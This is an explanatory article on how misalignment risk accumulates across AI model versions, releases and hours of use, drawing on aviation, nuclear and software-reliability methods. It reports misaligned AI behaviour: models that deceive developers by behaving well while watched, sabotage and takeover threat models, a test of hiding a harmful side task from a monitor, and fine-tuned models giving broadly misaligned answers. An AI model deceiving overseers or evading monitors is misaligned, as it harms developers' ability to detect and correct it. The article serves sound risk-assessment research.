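# What counts as one exposure when misalignment risk is added up across AI models and deployments

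## What is counted when misalignment risk is added up?

Misalignment risk is the chance that an AI system, acting on its own and against its developers' intentions, contributes to a catastrophe. The system might sabotage safety research, weaken its developer's computer security or escape its developer's control. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a similar definition in April 2026. Its threat model covers harm that an AI causes autonomously, whether the model intends the added risk or produces it as a side effect of a misaligned action. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic gives priority to actions that would make major harm by later, more powerful systems much more likely, so the early damage and the eventual catastrophe could come from different models.

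People usually state misalignment risk for one thing at a time, such as one model or one month. A risk that looks tolerable once may not be tolerable when repeated, as air travel shows. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), puts the rate of fatal accidents for 2021 to 2025 at one in every 5.6 million flights, a risk few passengers would worry about. But airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025. At that rate, a year brings about seven fatal accidents, and the chance of a year with none is roughly 1 in 1,000. There were eight in 2025. A safety regulator considering all flights can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from a passenger considering one, even though both start from the same rate.

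Misalignment risk from AI models has no agreed unit of exposure comparable to a flight in aviation. The unit could be a model, an update to a model, a copy running in a data centre or an hour that a copy runs, and the total depends heavily on which is used.

No developer publishes a probability of catastrophe that could be used in such a sum. Anthropic rates its risk in words. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". The catastrophe probabilities below are therefore illustrative, except for a few guesses and proposed limits that are attributed by name.

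### From one chance to a total

An exposure is one occasion, or one stretch of time, in which the harm could happen. The unit of exposure is whatever someone chooses to count as one exposure, such as a release, a model-year, or an hour of an agent's work. The hazard is the chance of the harm per unit of exposure, given that it has not yet happened. Cumulative risk is the chance that the harm happens at least once over all the exposures counted.

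The way from hazards to cumulative risk runs through the chance of escaping. Take the chance of getting through each exposure unharmed, multiply these chances together, and subtract the result from one:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose a developer passes through three exposures with hazards of 1, 2 and 3 percent. The chance of getting through all three is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.941, so the cumulative risk is about 5.9 percent. Adding the hazards gives 6 percent, which is close enough for most purposes. With many exposures, addition overstates the risk much more. A hundred exposures at 1 percent each give a cumulative risk of about 63 percent, while addition gives 100 percent. The 63 percent figure assumes that getting through one exposure doesn't change the chance at the next, which is false when the exposures share a flaw.

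When the danger is continuous, exposure can be measured in time. The economist Li Gan (2026) treats the loss of human control over AI this way in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. Conversely, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over some period corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

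A limit on risk needs a unit, just as an estimate of risk does. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example of a rule that a government could enforce, under which each company must incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month. The unit in this rule is a company-month. A company that stays just under the limit for a year incurs a total risk of about 11 percent. Five such companies accumulate 60 company-months and, if their risks are independent, a combined risk of about 45 percent, even though they all follow the rule.

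Reliability engineers measure failure per demand or over time, depending on how a system is used. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies this practice to AI. For a safety device that acts only when called upon, engineers use a probability of failure on demand, treating each demand as a separate trial, like a coin toss. For a system that runs continuously, they use a failure rate per hour, mile or transaction. Both figures depend on the mix of demands the system receives. A language model that fails once in 10,000 tasks for one user may fail far more often for another whose tasks are harder.

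### The candidate units

The units that someone might count for AI include these:

- A generation, meaning a major new model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as two configurations of one new model, so even here the count could be one or two.
- A point release, which is an updated version within a generation. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 a risk statement of their own, whereas Anthropic (2025) had judged that its risk report on Claude Opus 4 also covered Opus 4.1.
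- A fine-tuned variant, changed by additional training for a special purpose or customer, such as OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 adapted for programming.
- A checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training that can be run before any release. The research group EleutherAI published 154 of them for each model in its Pythia series.
- An internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Anthropic's "Model 2" is one: Axios described it as apparently more powerful than Mythos, with no plan for release.
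- An instance-hour, one running copy of a model working for one hour. Published counts more often use runs. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three security incidents, and a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked what period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered.
- A model still in service, counted for each year it stays in use. Paying ChatGPT users could still choose OpenAI's GPT-4o after GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August 2025.
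- Open weights, which anyone can download and run and which the developer cannot recall, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025.

These units overlap. An hour's work by one copy of Fable 5.1 is an instance-hour, but it also falls within the service life of a point release, which belongs to a generation. Giving each unit its own full chance of catastrophe and combining them all would count the same danger several times. The number of occasions for harm also depends on how each model is released, not just on how many models there are. The same model creates different amounts of exposure when users reach it through a company's own servers, when it is released in stages to a few users, and when its weights are published openly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly treats the choice of release strategy as a safety measure in its own right.

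### Version risk and use risk

Some units in the list count new models, and others count how much models are run. These two kinds of unit measure exposure to different risks. Version risk is the chance that a particular set of model weights is dangerously misaligned. (The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves.) Once training ends, the weights are either dangerous or not, even if nobody can tell which. Use risk is the chance, per hour or per action, that a dangerously misaligned model does serious harm. A developer takes on version risk by making new weights, and use risk by running them.

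Aircraft software poses the same problem, and Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, worked out the arithmetic for it. A program either contains a fault that could cause a catastrophic failure or it does not. If it does not, it will never fail in that way, however many flights it makes. If it does, each flight carries some chance of failure. The chance of surviving n flights is therefore the chance that the program is free of faults, plus the chance that it is faulty multiplied by the chance that a faulty program gets through n flights. With v for version risk and u for use risk per hour, the same reasoning gives a model running for n hours

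cumulative risk = v × (1 − (1 − u)ⁿ)

Suppose, for illustration, that v is 1 percent and that a dangerously misaligned model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing serious harm each hour.

| Hours of running | Chance of harm if the model is misaligned | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.095% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 1.0% |

The total rises with use until it levels off at the version risk. After 100,000 hours, another 900,000 add almost nothing, because a model that was going to do harm has almost certainly done it by then, and a safe model stays safe. Past that point, only new weights can raise the total much. Which precautions help also depends on the amount of use. At 1,000 hours, monitoring that halves the use risk nearly halves the total. At 100,000 hours, the same monitoring leaves the total at 0.99 percent, so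 a developer who wants a lower figure has to make training less likely to produce a dangerous model, or catch such a model and withdraw it.

Hours without harm are also evidence about the version. By Bayes' rule, 10,000 such hours in this example lower the chance that the model is dangerous from 1 percent to about 0.37 percent. Rushby and colleagues think aviation regulators rely on something similar when they certify an aircraft. Flight tests might include a thousand flights, while an aircraft type may make hundreds of millions over its lifetime, so the tests alone could never justify confidence in the whole lifetime. But regulators initially need confidence only for about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Each trouble-free period then supports confidence in the next, which includes more flights.

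That reassurance applies only partly to AI. Unlike a software fault, a misaligned model that deceives its developers might behave well for as long as harm would be caught or would achieve little. Its hours without incident would then be weak evidence about what it would do with better opportunities. The table keeps the use risk constant for simplicity, but the real risk could jump when the model gets new permissions.

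Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* separates much the same factors. Version risk rises because more capable models are more likely to be egregiously misaligned, meaning that they strategically deceive and work against their developers without anyone detecting it or training it away. The danger in use also rises, because companies use these models more and give them more freedom to act, and because the models are better at causing trouble when they try. The essay's author expects the probability of egregious misalignment to pass 5 percent well before the overall danger passes 3 percent of that of an AI takeover, though with less confidence if models' written reasoning stays readable. On this view, a developer could have good reason to distrust a model that still lacked the means to do much damage.

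The same essay also estimates the danger if companies make no special effort against hidden misalignment. AIs that triple the speed of AI research would be about as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of takeover. The guess rises to 5 percent for a tenfold speed-up and 25 percent for AIs just able to automate the research fully. Each guess is for a level of capability, so anyone multiplying it by a number of releases or hours would first have to decide how many of them it already includes.

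Gan draws a similar distinction, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates every month at that level. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing development adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, while a pause stops step hazard but not state hazard. State hazard is close to use risk. Step hazard differs from version risk in that it accumulates per unit of capability gained. Five small updates that together add as much capability as one large update carry the same step hazard, but they count as five versions instead of one.

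### How other fields chose a unit

Aviation has decades of data to inform its debate about what to count as one exposure. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) breaks down the 31 fatal accidents of 2016 to 2025 by phase of flight. Landing takes up about 1 percent of a typical 90-minute flight but accounts for 35 percent of the fatal accidents, while cruising takes up 57 percent of the time and accounts for 10 percent. Landing therefore has about 200 times as many fatal accidents per minute as cruising. Take-off, initial climb, final approach and landing together make up 6 percent of the flight and 70 percent of the fatal accidents.

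A long flight is hardly riskier than a short one. In *Measure for Measure*, the statistician Arnold Barnett (2007) found that of 15 fatal accidents on scheduled US domestic jet flights over twenty years, only one began at cruising altitude. He gives the example of a journey from Montreal to Vancouver with stops in Toronto and Calgary, which is about three times as risky as the nonstop flight. The distance and the time in the air are nearly the same, so estimates based on a rate per kilometre or per hour would give the two journeys nearly the same risk.

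The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. One airline might fly ten-hour routes and have a fatal accident every 4 million flights, while another flies one-hour routes and has one every 6 million. The short-haul airline is then safer per departure, but the long-haul airline looks almost seven times as safe per hour. The unit can also distort comparisons over time. Barnett and Alexander Wang pointed out in Flight Safety Digest's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000) that if the average trip gets longer, a rate per flying hour can change for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.

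Aviation still measures risk per hour for some purposes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite the US aviation regulator's limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, fewer than one per billion flight hours, and restate it as one per 114,155 aircraft-years. That conversion assumes every aircraft flies around the clock. The jets in Boeing's count averaged about 2,550 hours each in 2025, and at that rate a billion hours takes about 390,000 aircraft-years. The whole fleet together flies a billion hours in about 13 years. A figure per "model-year" also depends on an unstated assumption about how many copies of the model run and for how long.

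Nuclear engineers state the frequency of severe core damage per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. Epidemiologists use the person-year, so ten people followed for one year count the same as one person followed for ten. Such conventions matter for regulation because government agencies in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation commonly define acceptable levels of risk, as the think tank CFG found when it compared those industries with AI.

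Boeing counts departures because accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with flight hours, passenger miles or the number of airplanes in service. Misalignment has caused no catastrophes from which to calculate such correlations, so the choice of unit has to be based on how the harm would come about and on what can be learned from lesser incidents.

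## Why can the choice of unit change the total?

Consistent arithmetic gives the same total in any unit, just as a year of driving is equally dangerous whether we count it in trips or miles. Totals for AI differ because people apply a figure for one unit to another, and because they treat exposures as independent when all of them share the same flaw.

### Converting between units

Suppose that a generation of models carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and that its developer ships it as five point releases that contribute equally to that risk. If each release has a chance s of passing safely, then s⁵ = 0.99, so s is about 0.998 and the risk per release is about 0.2 percent. Assigning the full 1 percent to each release instead gives a total of 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent. That is about five times the original risk, although the models are the same.

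Logarithms make the conversion easier. Chances of survival multiply across exposures, so their logarithms add, and so does H = −ln(1 − p), the cumulative hazard that Gan uses for monthly risks. The generation's 1 percent risk gives an H of −ln(0.99), or 0.01005. Split equally among five updates, that is 0.00201 each, which the formula p = 1 − e^(−H) converts back to a risk of 0.2 percent. The split can be unequal as long as the parts add up to 0.01005. If one large update brings 60 percent of the hazard and four small ones bring 10 percent each, the large update has a risk of about 0.6 percent and each small one about 0.1 percent, and the total is still 1 percent.

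The same method converts years into months. Simply dividing the yearly risk by twelve works well for small risks and badly for large ones:

| Risk per year | Correct risk per month | Yearly risk divided by 12 | Yearly total that the divided figure gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.084% | 0.083% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.87% | 0.83% | 9.6% |
| 75% | 10.9% | 6.25% | 54% |

A limit on risk also has to be converted when the unit changes. *On The Issue of Integrated Risk* (Fleming, 2011) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced this problem when companies proposed modular plants, in which several small reactors together replace one large one. One option NRC staff considered was dividing the existing limit on core damage frequency among the modules. Without such a division, every module in an eight-module plant could meet the old limit while the plant's total frequency was nearly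 eight times that limit.

The NRC's safety goals referred to a "plant", which was ambiguous. The staff usually took the word to mean one reactor, but the safety reports of some facilities with several reactors seemed to use it for the whole facility. Fleming argues for counting the whole site, because people living nearby bear the risk from every reactor on it. A limit of 1 percent per AI generation would be just as ambiguous without a rule on whether the generation's point releases must share that 1 percent.

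Converting a risk estimate from one unit to another preserves the total, so it can't show whether that total is right. If every point release added as much new risk as the 1 percent first assigned to the whole generation, the right total would be 4.9 percent and the generation's figure would have been too low. Only evidence about how much releases differ can show which total is right.

### Exposures that share a flaw

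The risks from repeated uses of one model are not independent, because every use runs the same weights. Take a version risk v of 1 percent and a use risk u of 10 percent, where a use is now one task instead of one hour. Before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous, the chance that a given task leads to serious harm is 1 percent of 10 percent, or 0.1 percent. The model is either dangerous in all of a hundred tasks or in none, so the formula for version and use risk, v × (1 − (1 − u)ⁿ), gives a cumulative risk of 1.0 percent. Treating the tasks as a hundred independent chances of 0.1 percent would give 9.5 percent.

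| Uses | Cumulative risk with one shared model | Cumulative risk if the uses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.65% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 63% |

If 1,000 developers were in this position, each running its own model for 100 tasks and carrying on even after an incident, about ten would have a dangerous model. Those ten would have about ten incidents each, and the other 990 would have none. If the tasks were independent, there would still be about 100 incidents, but they would be scattered over about 95 developers. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one incident, so it depends on how the incidents are spread across developers as well as on their expected number.

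The two totals diverge once the number of uses approaches 1/u, which is ten in this example. Well before that point, even a dangerous model has probably not done any harm yet, and both methods give roughly n × v × u. With a use risk of one in a billion, the totals are still almost the same after a million uses. The shared flaw therefore matters most for models that would do harm soon after someone starts using them.

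Multiplying survival chances still works here if each hazard is calculated given that all earlier uses were harmless. The first use has a hazard of 0.1 percent. After ten harmless uses, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 1 percent to 0.35 percent, so the eleventh use has a hazard of only 0.035 percent. After fifty harmless uses, the hazard of the next use is about 0.0005 percent. Over any number of uses, the hazards add up to an H of at most 0.01005, the same as for a single 1 percent chance. The 9.5 percent figure comes from applying the first hazard to all hundred uses.

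The formula comes from a long-running problem in software engineering, and Rushby and colleagues applied it to aircraft certification. Earlier, Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, described two approaches. One is to estimate a program's failure rate by testing it under realistic conditions, and the other is to look for evidence that it has no dangerous faults. They combined the two and found the same cap, that the total can't exceed the chance that the program is faulty.

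They compare three kinds of system to show why the cap matters:

- The protection system of a nuclear reactor might face two demands a year for 30 years, or 60 in all.
- An airliner type with 400 aircraft, each making 300 flights a year for 30 years, makes 3.6 million flights.
- A car model that sells a million units, each making 300 trips a year for ten years, makes three billion trips.

If each use has a one in ten million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is very small for the reactor, 30 percent for the airliner and nearly 100 percent for the car. But if there is a 90 percent chance that the software has no dangerous fault, the lifetime risk is below 10 percent in all three cases, regardless of the number of demands, flights or trips.

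Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, suggest regarding a program as a random draw from all the programs that its development process could have produced. On that view, we can give a probability to whether a model's weights are dangerous, even though the answer is settled once training ends. A version risk of 1 percent means that one in a hundred training runs of the same kind would yield dangerous weights. Each new set of weights counts as one draw, no matter how many times it is run.

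### Flaws that only some exposures share

Real releases probably fall between complete sharing and independence. Five point releases may inherit one flaw from their common training, and each may also acquire flaws of its own. Nuclear engineers face the same mixture when they install several copies of a component for safety, and a standard tool for handling it is the beta-factor. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, defines the beta-factor as the probability that, if one channel of a system fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. In the hardware data Littlewood cites, it ranges from 0.07 to 0.4.

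For AI, the beta-factor β can represent the share of each release's version risk that comes from a flaw common to all five releases. In the following example, each release has a version risk of 1 percent and runs long enough that a dangerous one is sure to do harm.

| β | Cumulative risk over five releases |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.9% |
| 0.2 | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.0% |
| 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 1 (fully shared) | 1.0% |

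When n releases share a fraction β of their risk and the risks are small, the total is close to the risk of one release multiplied by β + n(1 − β). With half the risk shared, five releases carry about three times the risk of one.

Nuclear engineers usually worry about the opposite error, which is to underestimate risk by treating failures as independent. A cooling system with two pumps fails only if both pumps fail. Littlewood considers a case in which, one time in ten, conditions make every pump of the same type fail. The chance that both fail is then 0.1, but an engineer who assumed independence would calculate 0.01. A system that needs two of its three components to work can meet a target of one failure in 1,000 demands with a failure probability of up to 1.8 percent per component, if the components fail independently. With realistic common causes of failure, that probability has to be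 below about 0.5 percent.

Assuming independence has the opposite effect on the chance that at least one pump fails, which is 0.1 in Littlewood's case but would be 0.19 if the failures were independent. Both situations arise with AI. One dangerous release is enough for a catastrophe, so falsely assuming that releases are independent makes the total too high. Layered safeguards, such as two monitors watching the same agent, let harm through only when they fail together, so falsely assuming that they are independent makes the hazard of each exposure too low. A developer could make both mistakes in the same calculation, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

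A safeguard that might be perfect changes this arithmetic. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software and had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so its engineers might plausibly claim that it has no design faults at all. If both probabilities are known, an assessor can multiply the first system's failure rate by the chance that the second is imperfect. Imperfection is a fixed property of the second system, so the first system's failure on one demand is no evidence about it. Multiplying the two systems' failure rates would be wrong, because a demand that defeats one system is probably difficult and may defeat the other too.

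Assessors can still be wrong about something that affects both systems, such as the requirements for a safe shutdown. Littlewood and Rushby account for this with a separate term C, the chance of a common fault, and write the total as C + (1 − C) × D, where D is the risk from the particular design. The total cannot fall below C, however small D becomes. British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a C below one in 100,000.

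Fleming reports both effects in a 1983 study of the Seabrook nuclear station, which was to have two reactors. The study estimated 2.3 core damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. Doubling that gives 4.6 per 10,000 station-years, but the study's estimate was 4.3, because some accidents would damage both reactors and doubling counts those twice. The correction is small, but the estimated rate of accidents damaging both reactors, 0.32 per 10,000 station-years, was about 600 times the rate expected if the reactors' accidents were independent.

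That result surprised the analysts because the two reactors shared little equipment. But they shared a connection to the power grid and the tunnels that brought in cooling water. They also stood about 500 feet apart, so the same earthquake or flood could hit both, and engineers could have made the same design or maintenance error at both. The owners cancelled the second reactor, and later studies substantially lowered the estimates for the first.

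NRC staff have since done a similar analysis for another site with two reactors. *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) explains that adding up the risks of single reactors overstates the site's total whenever their accidents overlap. To estimate the overlap, the team gave each shared cause a coupling factor. Most common equipment failures got 0.2, meaning a 20 percent chance that a failure at one reactor also occurs at the other. Failure to restore grid power and certain earthquake damage got 1.0.

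The team chose high coupling factors to be cautious. High factors raise the calculated chance that both reactors fail together, but they lower the chance that at least one fails. Someone adding up AI risk across releases would therefore have to assume less coupling to be cautious. They would also need different factors for different flaws. A flaw from the original training might affect every release of a generation, while a mistake in the last stage of preparing one release might affect only that release.

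The nuclear industry can at least base such factors on records. US analysts now mostly use more detailed models than the beta-factor model, according to Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. The alpha-factor model gives a separate probability to each number of components that might fail together, so it can represent a flaw that affects three components out of five. Ma and colleagues estimate that, for one type of pump failure, about 1.1 percent of failures in a pair involve both pumps, or 3.5 percent when the cause is environmental. Their database lists 405 common-cause events from 1997 to 2020, but only 13 occurred in the last four years of that period, so the estimates are becoming harder to update. AI has no comparable record, so any value of β for releases is a guess.

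β may also change as safety improves. Littlewood points out that work on individual components may leave their common faults untouched. In the AI example, suppose that half of each release's 1 percent risk is shared, and that better testing of each release cuts the unshared half from 0.5 to 0.1 percent. Shared risk then makes up 83 percent of each release's remaining risk, up from 50 percent. The total over five releases is about 1.0 percent, but a developer who still assumed that half was shared would calculate 1.8 percent.

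### How far each error moves the total

Whatever the exposures have in common, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least the highest chance for any single exposure and at most the sum of all the chances. Five releases at 1 percent each therefore give a total between 1 and 5 percent, while a thousand exposures at 1 percent each give a total anywhere from 1 to 100 percent. This means someone can roughly estimate the total from a few large units without knowing how much the units have in common, but not from thousands of small ones.

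Wrongly assuming independence inflates the total and can make a sound estimate look mistaken. In the example with a use risk of 10 percent, someone who assumed independence would put the probability of harm within 1,000 uses at 63 percent. If no harm occurred, they might conclude that the original 1 percent version risk was far too high, even though 99 percent of models with that version risk would get through those uses without causing harm.

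Counting several independent draws as one understates the total risk. If a developer trains five models separately, each with an independent version risk of 1 percent, and uses them all heavily, the cumulative risk is 4.9 percent. Treating them as one model gives 1 percent.

Reusing a safety record can cause the same error. With a use risk of one in 10,000 per hour, 100,000 harmless hours lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 1 percent to about one in two million. If the developer then replaces the model with newly trained weights that are an independent draw, the version risk is 1 percent again, and relying on the old record would understate it by a factor of more than 20,000. If the developer only lightly updates the old weights, part of the record might still apply, depending on how much they changed.

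Cumulative risk doesn't measure how much harm occurs at once, which can be worse when AI agents share a flaw. If 100 agents each have a 1 percent chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 63 percent, but the chance that ten or more fail is below one in ten million. If all of them fail from the same flaw, the chance of any failure drops to 1 percent, but every failure involves all 100 agents.

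*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by Nagaraj and Lee of the Federal Reserve, addresses that concentration by modeling financial firms whose agents all rely on the same underlying AI model. It shows that, because the model is shared, adding more agents can't reduce expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, below a certain level. The numerical parameters are illustrative. The paper also covers agents that influence one another, which can fail together without sharing a flaw. It recommends limiting dependence on any one model in advance. A regulator who followed this advice by spreading the work over several independently trained models would make a simultaneous failure of all agents less likely, but would also add draws, which might raise the chance that at least one model is dangerous.

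### When the chances vary or are unknown

Differences in hazard between exposures cause little trouble if each hazard is known. Hazards of 1, 2 and 3 percent give almost exactly the same total as three hazards of 2 percent. A trend matters far more when only some of the hazards have been measured. If five releases have hazards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 percent, the total is about 3.1 percent, but measuring only the first release and multiplying by five would give 0.5 percent.

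Uncertainty about a hazard that all the exposures share, however, makes them dependent. Littlewood explains this for pumps. When one fails, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. The same applies to releases that share a training method of unknown quality. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the method is good and gives each release a version risk of 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it is bad and gives each a version risk of 9.1 percent. The average risk per release is 1 percent. If the first release is dangerous, the probability that the method is bad rises to 91 percent, and the risk for the next release rises from 1 to 8.3 percent.

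Harm is then more likely to come in clusters, and the chance of any harm is lower than the average suggests. Again assuming heavy use, the cumulative risk is 4.2 percent instead of 4.9 percent for five releases, and 19 percent instead of 63 percent for a hundred. The releases in this example are linked because nobody knows which kind of method produced them, not because they inherit flaws from one another.

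For a single model, the total is proportional to the version risk v, so the calculation needs only the average value of v. Using the average use risk u, however, can give the wrong total. If u is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in ten million, its average is about one in 2,000. Over 10,000 uses, with v at 1 percent, that average gives a cumulative risk of 0.99 percent. The correct figure is 0.50 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that u is the lower value, in which case a dangerous model would almost certainly do nothing in 10,000 uses.

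*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows that a record with no failures can put an upper limit on the risk even when u is unknown. The paper finds the value of u that would make future failure most likely, given that record. This worst value is neither very high nor very low, because with a very high u a faulty program would probably have failed already, and with a very low u even a faulty program would rarely fail. Exactly where it lies depends on the length of the record and of the period ahead. In one example, a system in a car model has an even chance of being free of faults. After a year without failure, its chance of getting through another year of equal use is above 80 percent even in the worst case.

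For a model with a version risk of 1 percent, their formula gives a risk of at most 0.25 percent over a further period as long as the harmless record. The maximum rises to about 0.7 percent for a period ten times as long, and approaches 1 percent as the period grows further. These limits hold only if future use resembles past use, so they would not hold if the model were given new permissions or were deceptive.

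Strigini and Povyakalo suggest estimating the version risk from similar products that the same organisation made by the same process, an approach that *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* also takes. They acknowledge that a product that has never failed may still contain a fault, and that the new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters. The second difficulty is especially serious for AI, because developers try to make each generation more capable than the last.

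The ceiling at v holds only if a safe model never does serious harm. Software engineers have relaxed the corresponding requirement that software be perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues analyse systems in which one channel is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, and Strigini and Povyakalo likewise allow for software whose failure probability is close to zero but not zero.

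Even a tiny remaining hazard matters if the model runs long enough. Suppose a dangerous model has a one in 10,000 chance of doing serious harm each hour, and an apparently safe one has a one in a billion chance. With v at 1 percent, the cumulative risk after a million hours is 1.1 percent, barely above the 1 percent ceiling. About 11,400 copies running around the clock would accumulate 100 million hours in a year. The cumulative risk would then be 10.4 percent, most of it from the apparently safe model's hazard.

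## When does a new version count as a new exposure?

A new version counts as a full new exposure to version risk if its training could make it dangerous whether or not the previous version was, and as no new exposure if the update can't affect whether the model is dangerous. A new generation trained from scratch comes close to a full exposure, and a small bug fix comes close to none. Most releases fall in between.

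### Anthropic's rule for new versions

Anthropic (2025) gives the most explicit published rule in its pilot report on sabotage risk, completed that October. The company had concluded, based partly on an alignment audit (a set of tests and reviews that look for dangerous goals), that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. It then needed to say which later models that conclusion would cover. Because small amounts of fine-tuning can change a model's alignment, Anthropic decided that nearly every newly fine-tuned model needs its own check before broad use, including use inside the company.

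The exception is a "patch", a small fine-tuning run on top of a model that Anthropic has already evaluated. The run must use less than 5 percent of the computation used to fine-tune the evaluated model, and Anthropic must not expect it to change the model's alignment.

Anthropic also listed other changes that would cast doubt on its conclusion until it had investigated them. They include:

- at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task that the model learns from by trial and reward) as the previous model the report covered, or an equivalent jump in pretraining;
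- an improvement in reasoning worth at least three months of progress by the leading models of early 2025;
- a new way of reasoning that leaves far more of it outside text that people can read;
- use in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model does.

The last of these doesn't require any change to the weights. Anthropic could need to reassess a model because the company had started using it differently.

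The rule led to different results for the models that followed Opus 4. Anthropic gave Opus 4.1 a lighter audit, made up of an automated search for bad behaviour, a published set of misalignment tests and SHADE-Arena, in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic found no major new concerns and decided that the existing report covered the model. The outside evaluator METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), relying partly on details Anthropic withheld from the public about how the two models differed.

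The report did not cover Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable than Opus 4, and both new models were better at recognising when someone was testing them, but Anthropic thought the models' alignment training had improved. A model can therefore need a new assessment because the old evidence applies less well to it, even if it is no more dangerous than its predecessor.

Anthropic repeated the rule in its February *Risk Report* (2026), with Opus 4.6 as the new reference model. It also slightly tightened the exception for patches, which now applied only if the company had good reason to expect no substantial change in behaviour. In its April risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped the numbers and wrote only that it would probably redo its analysis for training runs that could plausibly change the overall risk.

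A numerical rule is easier for outsiders to check, but its effect depends heavily on the baseline used for each number. The fivefold limit on reinforcement learning is measured against the last model the report covered. If three successive releases after Opus 4 each used four times as many episodes as the one before, the third would have used 64 times as many as Opus 4 without reaching the limit. That model would probably exceed the limit on reasoning progress, which is always measured against Opus 4.

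Patches raise the same problem. On a strict reading, the exception covers only a patch to an evaluated model, so a second patch would not qualify if the first had not been evaluated. On a looser reading, a developer could apply twenty patches without an audit, each using 4.9 percent of the original fine-tuning computation, for a total of 98 percent.

### Small changes with large effects

The 5 percent limit is not enough by itself, because a small training run can have a large effect on alignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Then they asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

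On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the answers called for AI to enslave humanity. On a broader set of questions, chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. "Emergent misalignment" is the name for this spread from a narrow bad behaviour to bad behaviour in general.

One of the control experiments is a problem for any rule based on computation. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The model trained on this data showed almost no emergent misalignment, although the original training run, which was practically the same size and taught the model to write the same code, had made it broadly misaligned.

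Both runs were also tiny compared with the fine-tuning that a company does to prepare a leading model for release, so they would almost certainly fall under the 5 percent limit. Only the other condition for a patch, that the developer doesn't expect alignment to change, could then rule them out as patches. A developer who knew that the training data contained hidden security flaws would presumably not call the run a patch, but one who thought it was ordinary programming data might.

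Later experiments made the effect stronger and easier to produce:

- Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The effect appeared in models with only half a billion parameters, and a very small add-on to the weights was enough to cause it in a larger one.
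- When Betley and colleagues published their work in *Nature* in January 2026, they had added GPT-4.1, a newer model, which gave misaligned answers about half the time.
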